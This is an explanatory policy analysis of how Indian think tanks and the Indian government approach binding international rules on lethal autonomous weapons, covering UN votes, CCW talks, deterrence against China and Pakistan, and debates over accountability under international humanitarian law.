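# Indian strategic think tanks on binding rules for autonomous weapons

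## India's official position and the rules under negotiation

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed for more than a decade whether these weapons need their own international rules. Indian researchers have argued since about 2016 over whether India should accept legally binding rules. Most of that argument has come from a few policy institutes in New Delhi and Bengaluru, joined by academics and retired officers. They disagree about how a treaty would affect India's security, which weapons it should cover, and whether the rules should take the form of a treaty.

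### Terms

No treaty defines LAWS. Campaigners tend to use a short definition, such as that of Human Rights Watch (2024), which describes autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. The difficulty is deciding how much a person must still do, which diplomats describe with three phrases. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while an officer watches, ready to switch it off, has a human on the loop. A drone that flies beyond radio range, looks for tanks and strikes the ones it finds operates with the human out of the loop.

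International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to all of these. It requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians (distinction), to refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and to take feasible steps to spare civilians (precaution). The dispute is over whether states need to add to it.

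### The talks in Geneva

States discuss LAWS mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and each state may choose which to join. India, for example, joined the amended protocol on mines, stopped making mines that detectors cannot find, and made its existing anti-personnel mines detectable. It has not joined the separate treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines. In a statement to the UN, India (2025) praised the mines protocol for taking account of "the legitimate defense requirements of States, especially those with long borders".

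Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has handled LAWS within the CCW. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Military powers like this arrangement. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), Russia called the group the "only and best forum" and credited it with balancing humanitarian concerns against defence interests. Campaigners dislike the arrangement for the same reason, and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) asks for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none".

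The group's best-known product is a list of eleven non-binding guiding principles, which the CCW states adopted in 2019. In 2023 the states gave the group a more ambitious task: to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Since 2024, the Netherlands, as chair, has presented the group with successive drafts of those elements in a "rolling text".

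The last four words of that mandate leave open the question that most divides governments. The instrument could be legally binding, meaning a treaty or a new CCW protocol that obliges the states that join it, or it could be a political declaration, a public commitment that creates no legal obligation. States agree more about content. Many favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest, though a state can support both tiers without wanting a treaty.

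### The institutes

Four institutes recur in the Indian debate. The Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA) in New Delhi is the closest to the state, since the defence ministry funds it. The Observer Research Foundation, also in Delhi, is private and has long had the Reliance business group among its main donors. It runs the annual Raisina Dialogue jointly with the foreign ministry. Carnegie India is the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank based in Washington. The Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru is an independent non-profit that also teaches public policy. All four publish the opinions of individual authors, so an MP-IDSA article isn't a statement of ministry policy, although its author may well know the officials who make that policy.

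On 28–30 January 2025 the defence and foreign ministries brought officials and researchers together at MP-IDSA for a seminar on military AI and LAWS. The programme, in MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in Military Domain & Emerging Technologies* (2025), lists the defence secretary and the head of the state's defence research organisation in the opening session. Charukeshi Bhatt of Carnegie India was scheduled to speak on how Indian think tanks might influence norms at the UN, Pranay Kotasthane of Takshashila on Indian leadership in the Global South, and R. Panwar, a retired lieutenant general, on ranking the risks of military AI. India's ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva was to brief the participants on the GGE.

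The third day was for government personnel only, and its first session was on the "determinants of our position". Outsiders could therefore put arguments to the people who write India's policy, but they were not in the room when officials drew conclusions. The organisers' concept note also treated India's adoption of these weapons as largely settled. It covered legal accountability and the ethics of delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, but it did not list the question of whether India should have such weapons at all, and it promised a road map for "integrating LAWS into India's defence framework".

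### From a vote against to a vote in favour

India was central to the Geneva talks at the start. Its ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the GGE in 2017 and 2018, when the group drafted most of what became the eleven principles. When Austria and other states took the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, India at first resisted the move, then came to accept it over two years.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | General Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | India |
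|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Against, in both votes |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Abstained in the Assembly |
| 2025 | 80/57 (draft L.41) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | In favour in the First Committee |

The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, votes on each draft some weeks before the full Assembly does. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* records that India, Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the 2023 draft in committee. When the full Assembly voted on 22 December, Niger no longer opposed the text, and India was one of four states against, according to the roll call in the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). China abstained, and Pakistan and the United States voted in favour.

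India's vote against the 2023 resolution does not establish what it thought of a binding treaty. The resolution did not start treaty negotiations; its main practical effect was a report by the Secretary-General on states' views. Two governments that opposed negotiating a treaty also voted in opposite ways. The United States voted for the resolution, but told the committee that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument and that it would support no process parallel to the GGE. Russia opposed any binding instrument and voted against the resolution, complaining that its sponsors meant to move the subject out of the GGE.

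India abstained on 2 December 2024. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and the other abstainers included China, Israel, Poland and Ukraine. The resolution set up two days of informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member. It went no further because a few states, above all the United States, "vigorously opposed" a mandate for treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

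The First Committee took up draft L.41 on 6 November 2025, and this time India voted in favour. In its explanation of vote, India acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns". It repeated that the CCW is the appropriate forum and recalled that the GGE was working on an instrument without prejudging its nature. Its one reservation was about a preambular paragraph affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. India abstained on that paragraph, arguing that human rights law falls outside the committee's subject matter. In the committee, 140 states supported the paragraph, none opposed it and nine abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). On a separate resolution about military AI in the same session, India (2025) said more bluntly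 that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict.

The choice of forum may explain why India's position changed between 2023 and 2025. The human rights wording can't, because the UN General Assembly had affirmed much the same thing in the resolution that India voted against. The 2025 text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), provides for no new consultations in New York. It asks the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument in the GGE, "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots regretted this modesty in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). On this reading, the sponsors moved towards India at least as much as India moved towards them. The 2024 vote fits less well, since India softened its position that year on the resolution that opened talks in New York, though the sponsors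 had promised that those talks would support the GGE.

India's 2025 explanation of vote contains no objection to the paragraph that looks ahead to negotiations, although that paragraph was among the more contested in the text, with five states voting against it and 13 abstaining in the committee. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the entry for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) in the UN's voting records.

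A further resolution came before the First Committee in October 2026, and 163 states supported it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The other 30 UN members opposed it, abstained or did not vote. The total alone does not show whether India supported it.

### The working paper of May 2025

India states its position most fully in *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a working paper for the GGE dated 16 May, less than four months after the seminar at MP-IDSA. The government argues that because technology is "value-neutral", regulation should deal with a weapon's use and effects rather than the technology inside it. Researchers call this effects-based regulation. India also wants access to technology for peaceful purposes to stay unrestricted, and it expects more precise targeting to reduce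 civilian deaths in some cases.

India's central commitment follows the two-tier approach. India supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and it asks the GGE to identify suitable regulations on the use of all other LAWS. It considers a weapon fully autonomous if a human is out of the loop throughout the identification, selection and engagement of a target, and it would exclude several classes of weapon from the framework. The first tier adds little to existing law, which already bars states from using weapons that cannot comply with IHL, as the General Assembly reaffirmed in December 2025. India would therefore give up little by agreeing to the prohibition, but new obligations could arise from the second tier.

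There India keeps a free hand. It calls human judgement and oversight essential, but adds that these may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. On that wording a decision made during testing, or when a commander sends the weapon out, could count as human oversight even if nobody approves the individual attack. Ultimate responsibility rests with the human operator or user. India asks the GGE not to prejudge the responsibility of states, which other bodies are discussing, though it does want the group to address governments that help terrorists obtain LAWS. (India has long accused Pakistan of sponsoring terrorism; the paper names no country.)

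Each state would implement any regulations "in accordance with national policies and requirements". The technical safeguards would be voluntary: automatic deactivation, testing and certification, training for operators and commanders, periodic reviews, protection against hacking, and some sharing of good practice between governments.

India refers to a "normative and operational framework and/or possible measures", without asking for a treaty or rejecting one. Its position is thus more open than the one Russia took in 2023. National implementation would not rule out a treaty, because states also carry out binding treaties through their own laws and military manuals. India's preference for voluntary safeguards and national discretion would fit easily in a political declaration, but it could also fit in a loosely worded protocol.

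### The September 2026 text and the Seventh Review Conference

In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states had taken that view, according to Automated Decision Research. Under the consensus rule, such a majority cannot decide anything by itself.

The GGE finished its work in the first week of September 2026, and that Saturday the Dutch foreign minister announced that the 128 parties had agreed on a text defining LAWS. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, noted that the text was not yet public. It also quoted Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group that funds work on policy issues, as naming India, the United States, Russia and Israel among the "key opponents of negotiations". This is the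 judgement of one group, which was critical of these governments. It is still consistent with India's vote ten months earlier, because a government can endorse "future negotiations" in New York and resist a start date in Geneva.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide on a start date, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November. The parties agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Conference president Julien Thoni, a Swiss diplomat, told AFP that some governments had refused the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The work returns to the GGE, and the instrument's legal status remains undecided. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down" because it sets no clear course towards a binding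 instrument.

Around 100 nations backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The report does not list India among the opponents, although Lex had grouped it with the same three governments in September. This omission from a news summary is weak evidence that India changed its position. Because the mandate required consensus, it is safer to infer only that India did not block it. Thoni described the task ahead as working out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation, which is close to the division India proposed in its working paper. Any draft the group produces by 2028 will again need the consent of all the parties, including India.

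## Deterrence and the technology gap with China

The security argument against binding rules is that a treaty signed now would make India's lag behind China in developing autonomous weapons permanent. India has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan, and proponents of this argument believe autonomous weapons will give an advantage to the armies that have them. They conclude that India should keep its options open.

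Meghna Pradhan, a research analyst at MP-IDSA, comes closest to stating the full argument in *India and the Global LAWS Debates* (2025). She writes that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal and China's military modernisation give New Delhi reason to keep full technological flexibility. She points to Chinese work on "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese military's term for building AI into its weapons and command systems. She concludes that India must not let itself be tied down by rules that "favour technologically more advanced nations", including China. She cites as a precedent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India refused to join. Beyond that analogy, she doesn't explain how rules on LAWS would favour the more advanced side, and she doesn't compare Indian weapons with Chinese ones. Other Indian authors supply more of the evidence, though some drew different conclusions from it.

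### What India would use autonomy for

The most detailed early case came from Carnegie India. R. Shashank Reddy's *India and the Challenge of Autonomous Weapons* (2016) starts from the fact that machines can stand guard at any hour and in any weather. On the Siachen Glacier, high in the Himalayas on the border with Pakistan, India had lost 883 soldiers to the weather since 1984. In 2014 India recorded more than 175 infiltration attempts across the Line of Control, the military boundary with Pakistan. Reddy thought that a sentry gun like South Korea's SGR-1, which has an automatic mode, would probably stop infiltrators better than patrols do. He expected similar benefits on the empty mountain stretches of the frontier with China. He also wanted autonomous systems to protect Indian satellites, since China can destroy satellites in orbit and a defence would have to launch interceptors within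 seconds.

The Siachen deaths are a reason to have fewer soldiers on the glacier, but robots could replace some of them without firing autonomously, because an operator off the glacier could approve each shot. The satellite example is stronger because an interception has to happen in seconds, which leaves no time for a person to deliberate. But an interceptor attacks a missile, and Reddy himself noted that weapons aimed at objects are less controversial than weapons that can kill people.

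Eight years later, Charukeshi Bhatt and Tejas Bharadwaj updated the list in *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), also for Carnegie India. They describe surveillance and counter-terrorism along rough, remote borders, operations where an enemy has cut off information, and patrols against piracy in the Indian Ocean. Their maritime example is an uncrewed MQ-9B SeaGuardian aircraft that India sent to assess a hijacked ship in the Arabian Sea. They also name two autonomous systems that India's defence industry already has: a countermeasure dispenser, which releases decoys, and an "intelligent" towing system for artillery. None of these selects and attacks targets on its own, so a treaty on LAWS would not restrict any of them.

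Operating under jamming is the use of autonomy that matters most for the treaty question. When an enemy blocks the radio link to a drone, the operator can no longer approve an attack, so the drone must either abort the attack or carry it out without approval. A rule requiring human approval would force it to abort, which would be a real military disadvantage.

On combat experience, Bhatt and Bharadwaj say only that reports from Ukraine, Gaza and Libya suggest that weapons with some autonomous capabilities may already be in use. They name two drones, the Saker Scout and the Kargu-2, and Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets to human analysts and is not itself an autonomous weapon. Pradhan also mentions Ukraine and Gaza in passing. Her paper appeared on 22 May 2025, twelve days after a ceasefire ended four days of fighting in which India and Pakistan both used drones, but she draws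 no evidence from that conflict. The claim of military advantage therefore relies mostly on plausible uses. None of these authors compares how a weapon performs with and without a person approving its attacks.

### Ahead of Pakistan, behind China

In *Command and Ctrl* (2016), Bedavyasa Mohanty of the Observer Research Foundation worried that autonomous weapons would offset India's conventional military superiority in its region. Pakistan would want them to close the gap and would probably get them from China, which already had "a significant headstart". Mohanty therefore wanted India to invest in research and to seek international rules that would let it import the key technologies, above all from the United States. He also complained that export controls such as those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of arms-exporting states, held back Indian research. That complaint is much weaker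 now because India joined the group in December 2017.

Pradhan assumes that India is weak. This is compatible with Mohanty's premise, since India can be stronger than Pakistan and weaker than China, and Mohanty's argument already relied on China's lead. There is also some support for the supply route Mohanty feared. Kartik Bommakanti's *A.I. in the Chinese military* (2020), an Observer Research Foundation paper, cites an American analyst's finding that China already exports armed autonomous platforms, and lists Pakistan among its most important markets.

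But the two premises have different consequences for a treaty. A state with stronger conventional forces usually gains when both sides give up a new weapon that could cancel its lead, so an effective ban binding India and Pakistan would preserve the superiority Mohanty wanted to protect. He opposed limits on development because he did not expect them to work, since new rules take years to agree, the technology moves faster, and much of it comes out of civilian research.

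Whether a ban would serve India against China depends on which army autonomous weapons would help. Mohanty assumed they would help the weaker army, at least when Pakistan was the weaker one. Bommakanti fears they will help the stronger one, and writes that AI could tilt the balance decisively towards China, at least along the disputed boundary. India should want these weapons if Mohanty's assumption also holds in the Himalayas, but if Bommakanti is right, an effective ban would spare India a contest it is likely to lose. Which army the weapons would help is perhaps the main open question in the security argument, and neither author tests it.

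Pakistan has called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. Reddy advised against taking this at face value, because Pakistan had once called for a nuclear-free South Asia while developing nuclear weapons. This history is a good reason for India to want a treaty whose compliance it can verify, but a weaker reason to refuse one, since Pakistan's signature would at least create an obligation that doesn't exist now.

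Mohanty and Reddy, both writing in 2016, supported international rules. Mohanty wanted specialised norms on the use of autonomous weapons and an agreed definition of "meaningful human control". Reddy recommended that India develop the weapons, press for international regulation of their development, use and trade rather than a ban, and adopt domestic rules early to influence those of other countries. He also thought it would be highly unethical to deploy the weapons along international borders before it was settled who is liable when they kill civilians.

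### How large the gap is

Bommakanti offers the fullest Indian comparison of the two countries. He describes how Chinese doctrine moved from mechanised warfare to "informationised" warfare, which centres on networks and data, and then to "intelligentised" warfare. He warns that his figures are approximate and mostly stop at 2018.

| Measure, from Bommakanti | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Total research and development spending | $409.2 billion | $50.3 billion |
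| Industrial robots installed, 2018 | 154,000 | 4,800 |
| Military AI research and development, 2018 | $0.3–2.7 billion | No figure |

China's total research spending was about eight times India's, but the table's first two rows measure general economic strength, and only the last concerns military AI. That row's figures come from researchers at Georgetown University in Washington, and the upper estimate is nine times the lower one. Bommakanti could not find out how much funding India's military AI laboratory receives. China is almost certainly ahead, but nobody in this literature has measured by how much.

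He notes that China had a stealth attack drone in service, was converting old T-59 tanks into unmanned ones, and had flown high-altitude drones from Tibet during the 2017 stand-off with India at Doklam. For India he could cite little more than the Muntra, an unmanned tracked vehicle with versions for reconnaissance, surveillance and finding mines. He calls India's efforts "modest, if not outrightly negligible" next to China's. He also lists Chinese weaknesses, including a shortage of talent, poor software platforms, a weak semiconductor industry and a Communist Party leadership that likes to centralise command. He found no evidence that China wanted to remove people from warfare completely.

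More recent Indian writing expresses just as much concern. *The People's Liberation Army's Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2025), from the Delhi army think tank CLAWS, describes Chinese "loyal wingman" drones meant to accompany piloted fighters on reconnaissance, electronic warfare and strike missions. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) calls Chinese intelligentisation India's primary security challenge. Its examples include military language models, built on those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, that turn raw intelligence into finished reports and recommendations. In the commentary *Meeting China's Militarisation of AI* (2026), veteran journalist Prakash Nanda expects effects on the border and at sea, as well as on nuclear stability.

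Much of the AI gap that Indian authors describe lies outside any treaty on LAWS. For example, a language model that writes intelligence reports is not a weapon, so a LAWS treaty would not take it away from China or stop India from building one. The broader the gap, the smaller the share of it that such a treaty could make permanent.

The gap also has causes at home. Bommakanti's *AI in the Indian Armed Services* (2021) found that the forces were using some AI but that their published doctrines barely mentioned it, if at all. Reddy recalled that in 2013 India's defence research agency had promised "robotic soldiers" by about 2023, and he warned about the agency's missed deadlines and exaggerations. Anit Mukherjee's *A Halting Turn* (2026) is more favourable about recent military reforms and notes that annual defence exports grew from about $60 million to $4 billion in twelve years. But he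 says start-ups with usable products sometimes still face an "archaic, slow and process driven procurement system". No LAWS treaty constrained India during these years. Keeping the option open is useful only if India acts on it, and Mohanty was already urging investment in 2016.

### The lock-in claim

A ban that China and India both obeyed would hurt China more, because China would lose whatever its larger investment had bought. The lock-in claim therefore holds only if China would cheat, define its own weapons out of the ban, or stay outside the treaty. Pradhan states none of these conditions. She even lists China among some 30 states that support a complete ban on developing, producing and using LAWS. If that were accurate, a ban ought to worry Beijing more than New Delhi.

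China's real position is much narrower. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva said that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked for details, the delegation said that it meant a ban on use but not on development or production, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). A Chinese position paper issued a few days earlier had given LAWS five characteristics:

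- a lethal payload;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to terminate the weapon once it has started;
- killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- the ability to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations.

The American analyst Elsa Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, showed that China's definition excludes weapons with a working off switch and weapons that can tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. A drone that searches for tanks for an hour and destroys those it finds, while a distant operator can call it back, is a LAWS on the usual definition but not on China's. Kania noted that the Chinese military's own dictionary described an AI weapon far more broadly, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. On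 the day of the delegation's announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five characteristics. It proposed a legal prohibition on weapons that have all of them and left each country to decide its own measures for the rest. Since a weapon that kills regardless of its target already violates IHL, this prohibition would not require China to give up any weapon it could lawfully use.

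A treaty with China's definition would not put India at a disadvantage either, because it would restrict both countries equally little and India could go on building everything that China builds. India would lose out only if the two governments applied the same text differently. A vague phrase such as "human control" might allow that, if China read it narrowly while public opinion held India to a stricter reading. Kania, with the United States in mind, suspected that China might use the issue to put pressure on militaries whose democratic societies are sensitive to it. Extending this suspicion to India is reasonable but conjectural, and the risk of different readings is also a reason to bargain hard over definitions. India's own definition of a fully autonomous weapon is wider than China's because it does not depend on whether anyone can switch the weapon off, although India would prohibit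 only some of the weapons its definition covers.

Cheating is a more serious worry. Mohanty observed that these technologies are surrounded by secrecy and develop in small steps, often for civilian purposes. A drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't, because the difference can be in the software. India could hide such software too, and no Indian author here shows that China would do so more easily. But a one-party state with a controlled press presumably runs less risk of exposure.

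A ban on use alone, as China has proposed, would raise a related problem because China could develop and stockpile the weapons, then break the ban in wartime with the larger arsenal. It would also let India keep working to catch up, so it would not freeze the technology gap. Mohanty preferred to regulate use and leave development free, and the prohibition India supported in 2025 is also on use. An objection to this feature of the Chinese proposal would therefore apply to those positions too.

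China might well also stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. It abstained on the UN General Assembly's LAWS resolutions in 2023 and 2024, and its *Working paper* (2025) calls the CCW the most appropriate forum, stresses consensus and "legitimate military security needs", and does not ask for a ban on LAWS. But India could also refuse to join, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Within the CCW, India can block a text it considers unequal. Pradhan's more practical fear was that the General Assembly would take over once the GGE's mandate ended in 2026. That has not happened so far, because the November 2026 agreement kept the talks in the CCW.

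The lock-in argument is therefore a sound objection to only some binding rules, such as a broad ban that India joins and China doesn't, or one that China can break undetected.

### Faster decisions between nuclear powers

Critics can use the security argument's first premise, that India's rivals have nuclear weapons, against it. Nuclear weapons make mistakes at the border unusually dangerous, and autonomous weapons leave less time to correct them. Bhatt and Bharadwaj mention the concern about "flash wars", in which fighting escalates beyond human control. In a hypothetical case, a sentry gun mistakes a lost patrol for an attack. A system on the other side returns fire before either headquarters knows what happened, and both governments then have to respond to deaths that neither ordered.

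An SGR-1 doesn't move, so installing one on a disputed border amounts to building permanent infrastructure, which India and China already quarrel about. Reddy warned in 2016 that this could raise tensions, and that India would have to accept similar deployments by China, Pakistan or both. Another worry is that governments will go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. Pakistan raised this at the CCW in April 2016, where India's ambassador also warned against encouraging states to resort to force "in the expectation of lesser casualties".

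Mohanty reported one possible reply. Militaries divide an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, and some analysts hold that engaging takes the least time. If so, armies would gain little by removing the person who approves the shot, and would be unlikely to do so soon. This answers the objection but removes much of the claimed military advantage. If approval takes almost no time, a rule requiring it puts India at little disadvantage, except where jamming has cut the link or where, as Mohanty allowed for naval and air warfare, a response has to be very fast. AI can also speed up the earlier stages, which leaves commanders less time to think even when one of them approves the shot.

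Another reply is that states can limit autonomy to defence. Bommakanti thought automated Chinese air and missile defences might not pose much of a threat to India, unlike unmanned strike aircraft or AI-driven rockets. States could write that distinction into a treaty, but Reddy cautioned that it doesn't always hold, since a sentry gun mounted on wheels can move in search of targets.

China may also hold back for its own reasons. Kania thought it unlikely that the Chinese military would deploy fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders hesitate to trust even their own officers with much freedom. Such restraint would make accidental escalation less likely and make it less urgent for India to match weapons that China may never release from human control.

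As a safeguard, Pradhan says Indian prototypes should have "meaningful human-in-the-loop controls". If she means that a person approves each attack, the prototypes would not be LAWS, and a ban on LAWS would not forbid anything she recommends. The freedom she defends would then be a precaution in case China fields such weapons and India has to follow. Reddy had pointed out that a country can develop autonomous weapons without deploying them, and a ban only on their use would leave India free to do that.

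## Sovereignty, equal obligations and the scope of a ban

Indian writers who ask which treaty terms the country could accept usually begin with the arms-control treaties it has already joined or refused.

### What India has signed and refused

Pradhan infers from that record that India accepts arms control when the obligations are equal and the treaty does no special harm to Indian security. She writes that India refused the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty because they were discriminatory bargains that would have weakened its deterrent while other countries kept theirs. It stayed out of the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because of its border with Pakistan. It did join the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, perhaps, she suggests, because they impose "universal and verified bans".

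| Treaty | Same duties for every member? | Check on compliance | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No, it recognises five nuclear-armed states | International inspections | Outside |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Yes, but some states had already tested extensively | Worldwide monitoring network | Outside |
| Ottawa Convention | Yes | Mostly members' own reports | Outside |
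| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | International inspections | Member |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No verification system | Member |

India's membership of the biological convention contradicts the point about verification. In *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS*, a Takshashila paper, Adya Madhavan (2025) rates that convention's ease of verification as "very low" and that of the landmine convention, which India refused to join, as high.

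Equality doesn't explain the landmine decision either, because the convention binds all its members in the same way. The same duty does burden a country with long, disputed borders more than it burdens New Zealand, as a defender of Pradhan's rule could point out, but nearly every treaty burdens some members more than others. If equality had to account for such differences, "equal" would mean little more than "acceptable to India". The explanation that fits all five cases is how much India would have to give up. It kept the nuclear weapons and mines it considered necessary and gave up weapons it thought it could do without, including a stockpile of chemical weapons that it finished destroying in 2009. If the pattern holds for LAWS, the government will care less about equal duties and inspections than about which weapons it would lose.

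### Regulating effects and leaving technology alone

India tries to limit that loss through effects-based regulation, which does not restrict a weapon's technology. Pradhan's model is CCW Protocol IV on blinding lasers (her brief calls it Protocol VI at one point). It bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. She argues that states likewise shouldn't judge LAWS solely by the sophisticated technology that makes them autonomous.

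The comparison is weaker than it looks because a blinding laser causes a distinctive injury that a treaty can name, while autonomy does not. A missile does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the target. A rule about effects alone would therefore add little to what IHL already forbids. India doesn't apply the principle strictly in its own working paper, where it traces the legal and ethical questions to "the delegation of life and death decisions to machines", a concern about who decides, regardless of the effect.

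*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues the opposite, that oversight should rest on a system's technical behaviour. It gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Testing could reveal this fault before an attack, whereas regulators who looked only at effects would discover it afterwards. India recommends testing, but only as a voluntary measure.

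Varada Arora, in *India, Autonomous Weapons, And The Effects-Based Premise Of International Humanitarian Law* (2026), calls the doctrine coherent but unstable. It works when a weapon carries out a judgement that a person has made. An officer who sends a missile at a particular bridge has decided that the bridge is a military target and that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, and the law can assess that decision. Arora argues that the doctrine fails when the weapon itself does the legal reasoning about distinction and proportionality. The problem is most serious in criminal law, which assumes that a person committed the act. Arora accepts that India's refusal of unequal treaties is strategically rational, but notes that this only explains why India wants existing law to suffice and does not show that it does.

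The retired general R. S. Panwar (2024) gives the best reply in *A Qualitative Risk Evaluation Model for AI-Enabled Military Systems*. He holds that people always choose the targets, because somebody has to describe them to the weapon. The description may be explicit, such as the electronic signature of one mobile radar, or set parameters, such as enemy tanks in a given area within a given time. The weapon only finds what matches, and whoever described the targets remains responsible for distinction and proportionality. A weapon that drew up its own target list would need artificial general intelligence, which he places in "the realm of fantasy".

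This answers Arora for a tank column in an empty desert. In a town, though, proportionality depends on who is next to the tank when the weapon finds it. The person who writes the target description can't know that in advance, so either the weapon assesses proportionality or nobody does. Panwar would rely on rules of engagement to keep such weapons away from civilians, but a treaty could contain that kind of restriction on use. His point about target lists also depends on the limits of AI in 2024, so it weakens as AI improves.

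Arora's real-world example, the Kargu-2, is also doubtful. According to a UN report, this Turkish drone may have hunted down fighters in Libya without human command in 2020, but Madhavan notes that Turkey denied the autonomous use and that the report lacked certainty. The legal argument doesn't need the example, because it concerns how the law could address such an attack if one took place.

Bashir Ali Abbas had already found a similar gap in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems under Existing Norms of International Humanitarian Law* (2020), an article in MP-IDSA's journal that examines who would answer for an unlawful attack. When a human is in the loop, he holds the person who gives the final order to fire responsible. When a human is on the loop, he applies command responsibility, under which commanders answer for breaches they knew about, or had the information to foresee, if they failed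 to take feasible steps to prevent them. He considers existing law sufficient for both cases, but wants new rules, or at least a coherent restatement of the old ones, for weapons with the human out of the loop. He still thinks a blanket ban is premature, and another MP-IDSA article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Legal Regime*, dismisses calls for one as "wishful thinking" and recommends regulation.

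Much of the law Abbas cites comes from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which India never joined. Command responsibility still binds India as customary law, but the protocol's duty to review the legality of new weapons before deployment does not. Existing law therefore places fewer obligations on India than on the protocol's members, which makes it harder to argue that existing law is enough.

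India could answer both critics with its working paper's position that ultimate responsibility always rests with the human operator or user. Panwar agrees, arguing that a machine can't be a responsible agent. But an officer who launches a properly tested weapon in good faith may lack the knowledge or intent that a war-crimes conviction usually requires. In that case, only the state could be held responsible for any unlawful deaths. Madhavan recommends that states accept ultimate responsibility for everything their LAWS do in combat, but India has asked the GGE not to prejudge the matter.

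### India's limits applied to the Harpy

Abbas wrote in 2020 that no country had yet deployed LAWS in an offensive role. Panwar disagrees, citing the Israeli Harpy, which he describes as a fully autonomous offensive weapon that militaries have used for decades. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source. *Human Beings and Human Doings* (Jaymanne, 2025) describes it as able to trace, select and engage targets on its own. India and China have reportedly bought it.

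India would limit any framework in several ways but has not said how these limits would apply to the Harpy. The application below is an inference from the working paper's wording, not an Indian position.

India considers both a weapon's design and its effect when judging whether it is lethal. The Harpy is designed to destroy equipment, but its warhead can kill a radar crew. Panwar calls it lethal. If a ban covered only lethal systems, however, a government that wanted to exempt the Harpy could argue that it is not designed to kill.

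Limiting a ban to systems designed for use against humans would exempt the Harpy, however the question of lethality is answered, because the weapon looks for a radar signal. It would also exempt a drone that hunts tanks, even though tanks have crews. India's stated reason for the limit is that the difficult questions arise from machines deciding over life and death, but the crews of radars and tanks are subject to such decisions too.

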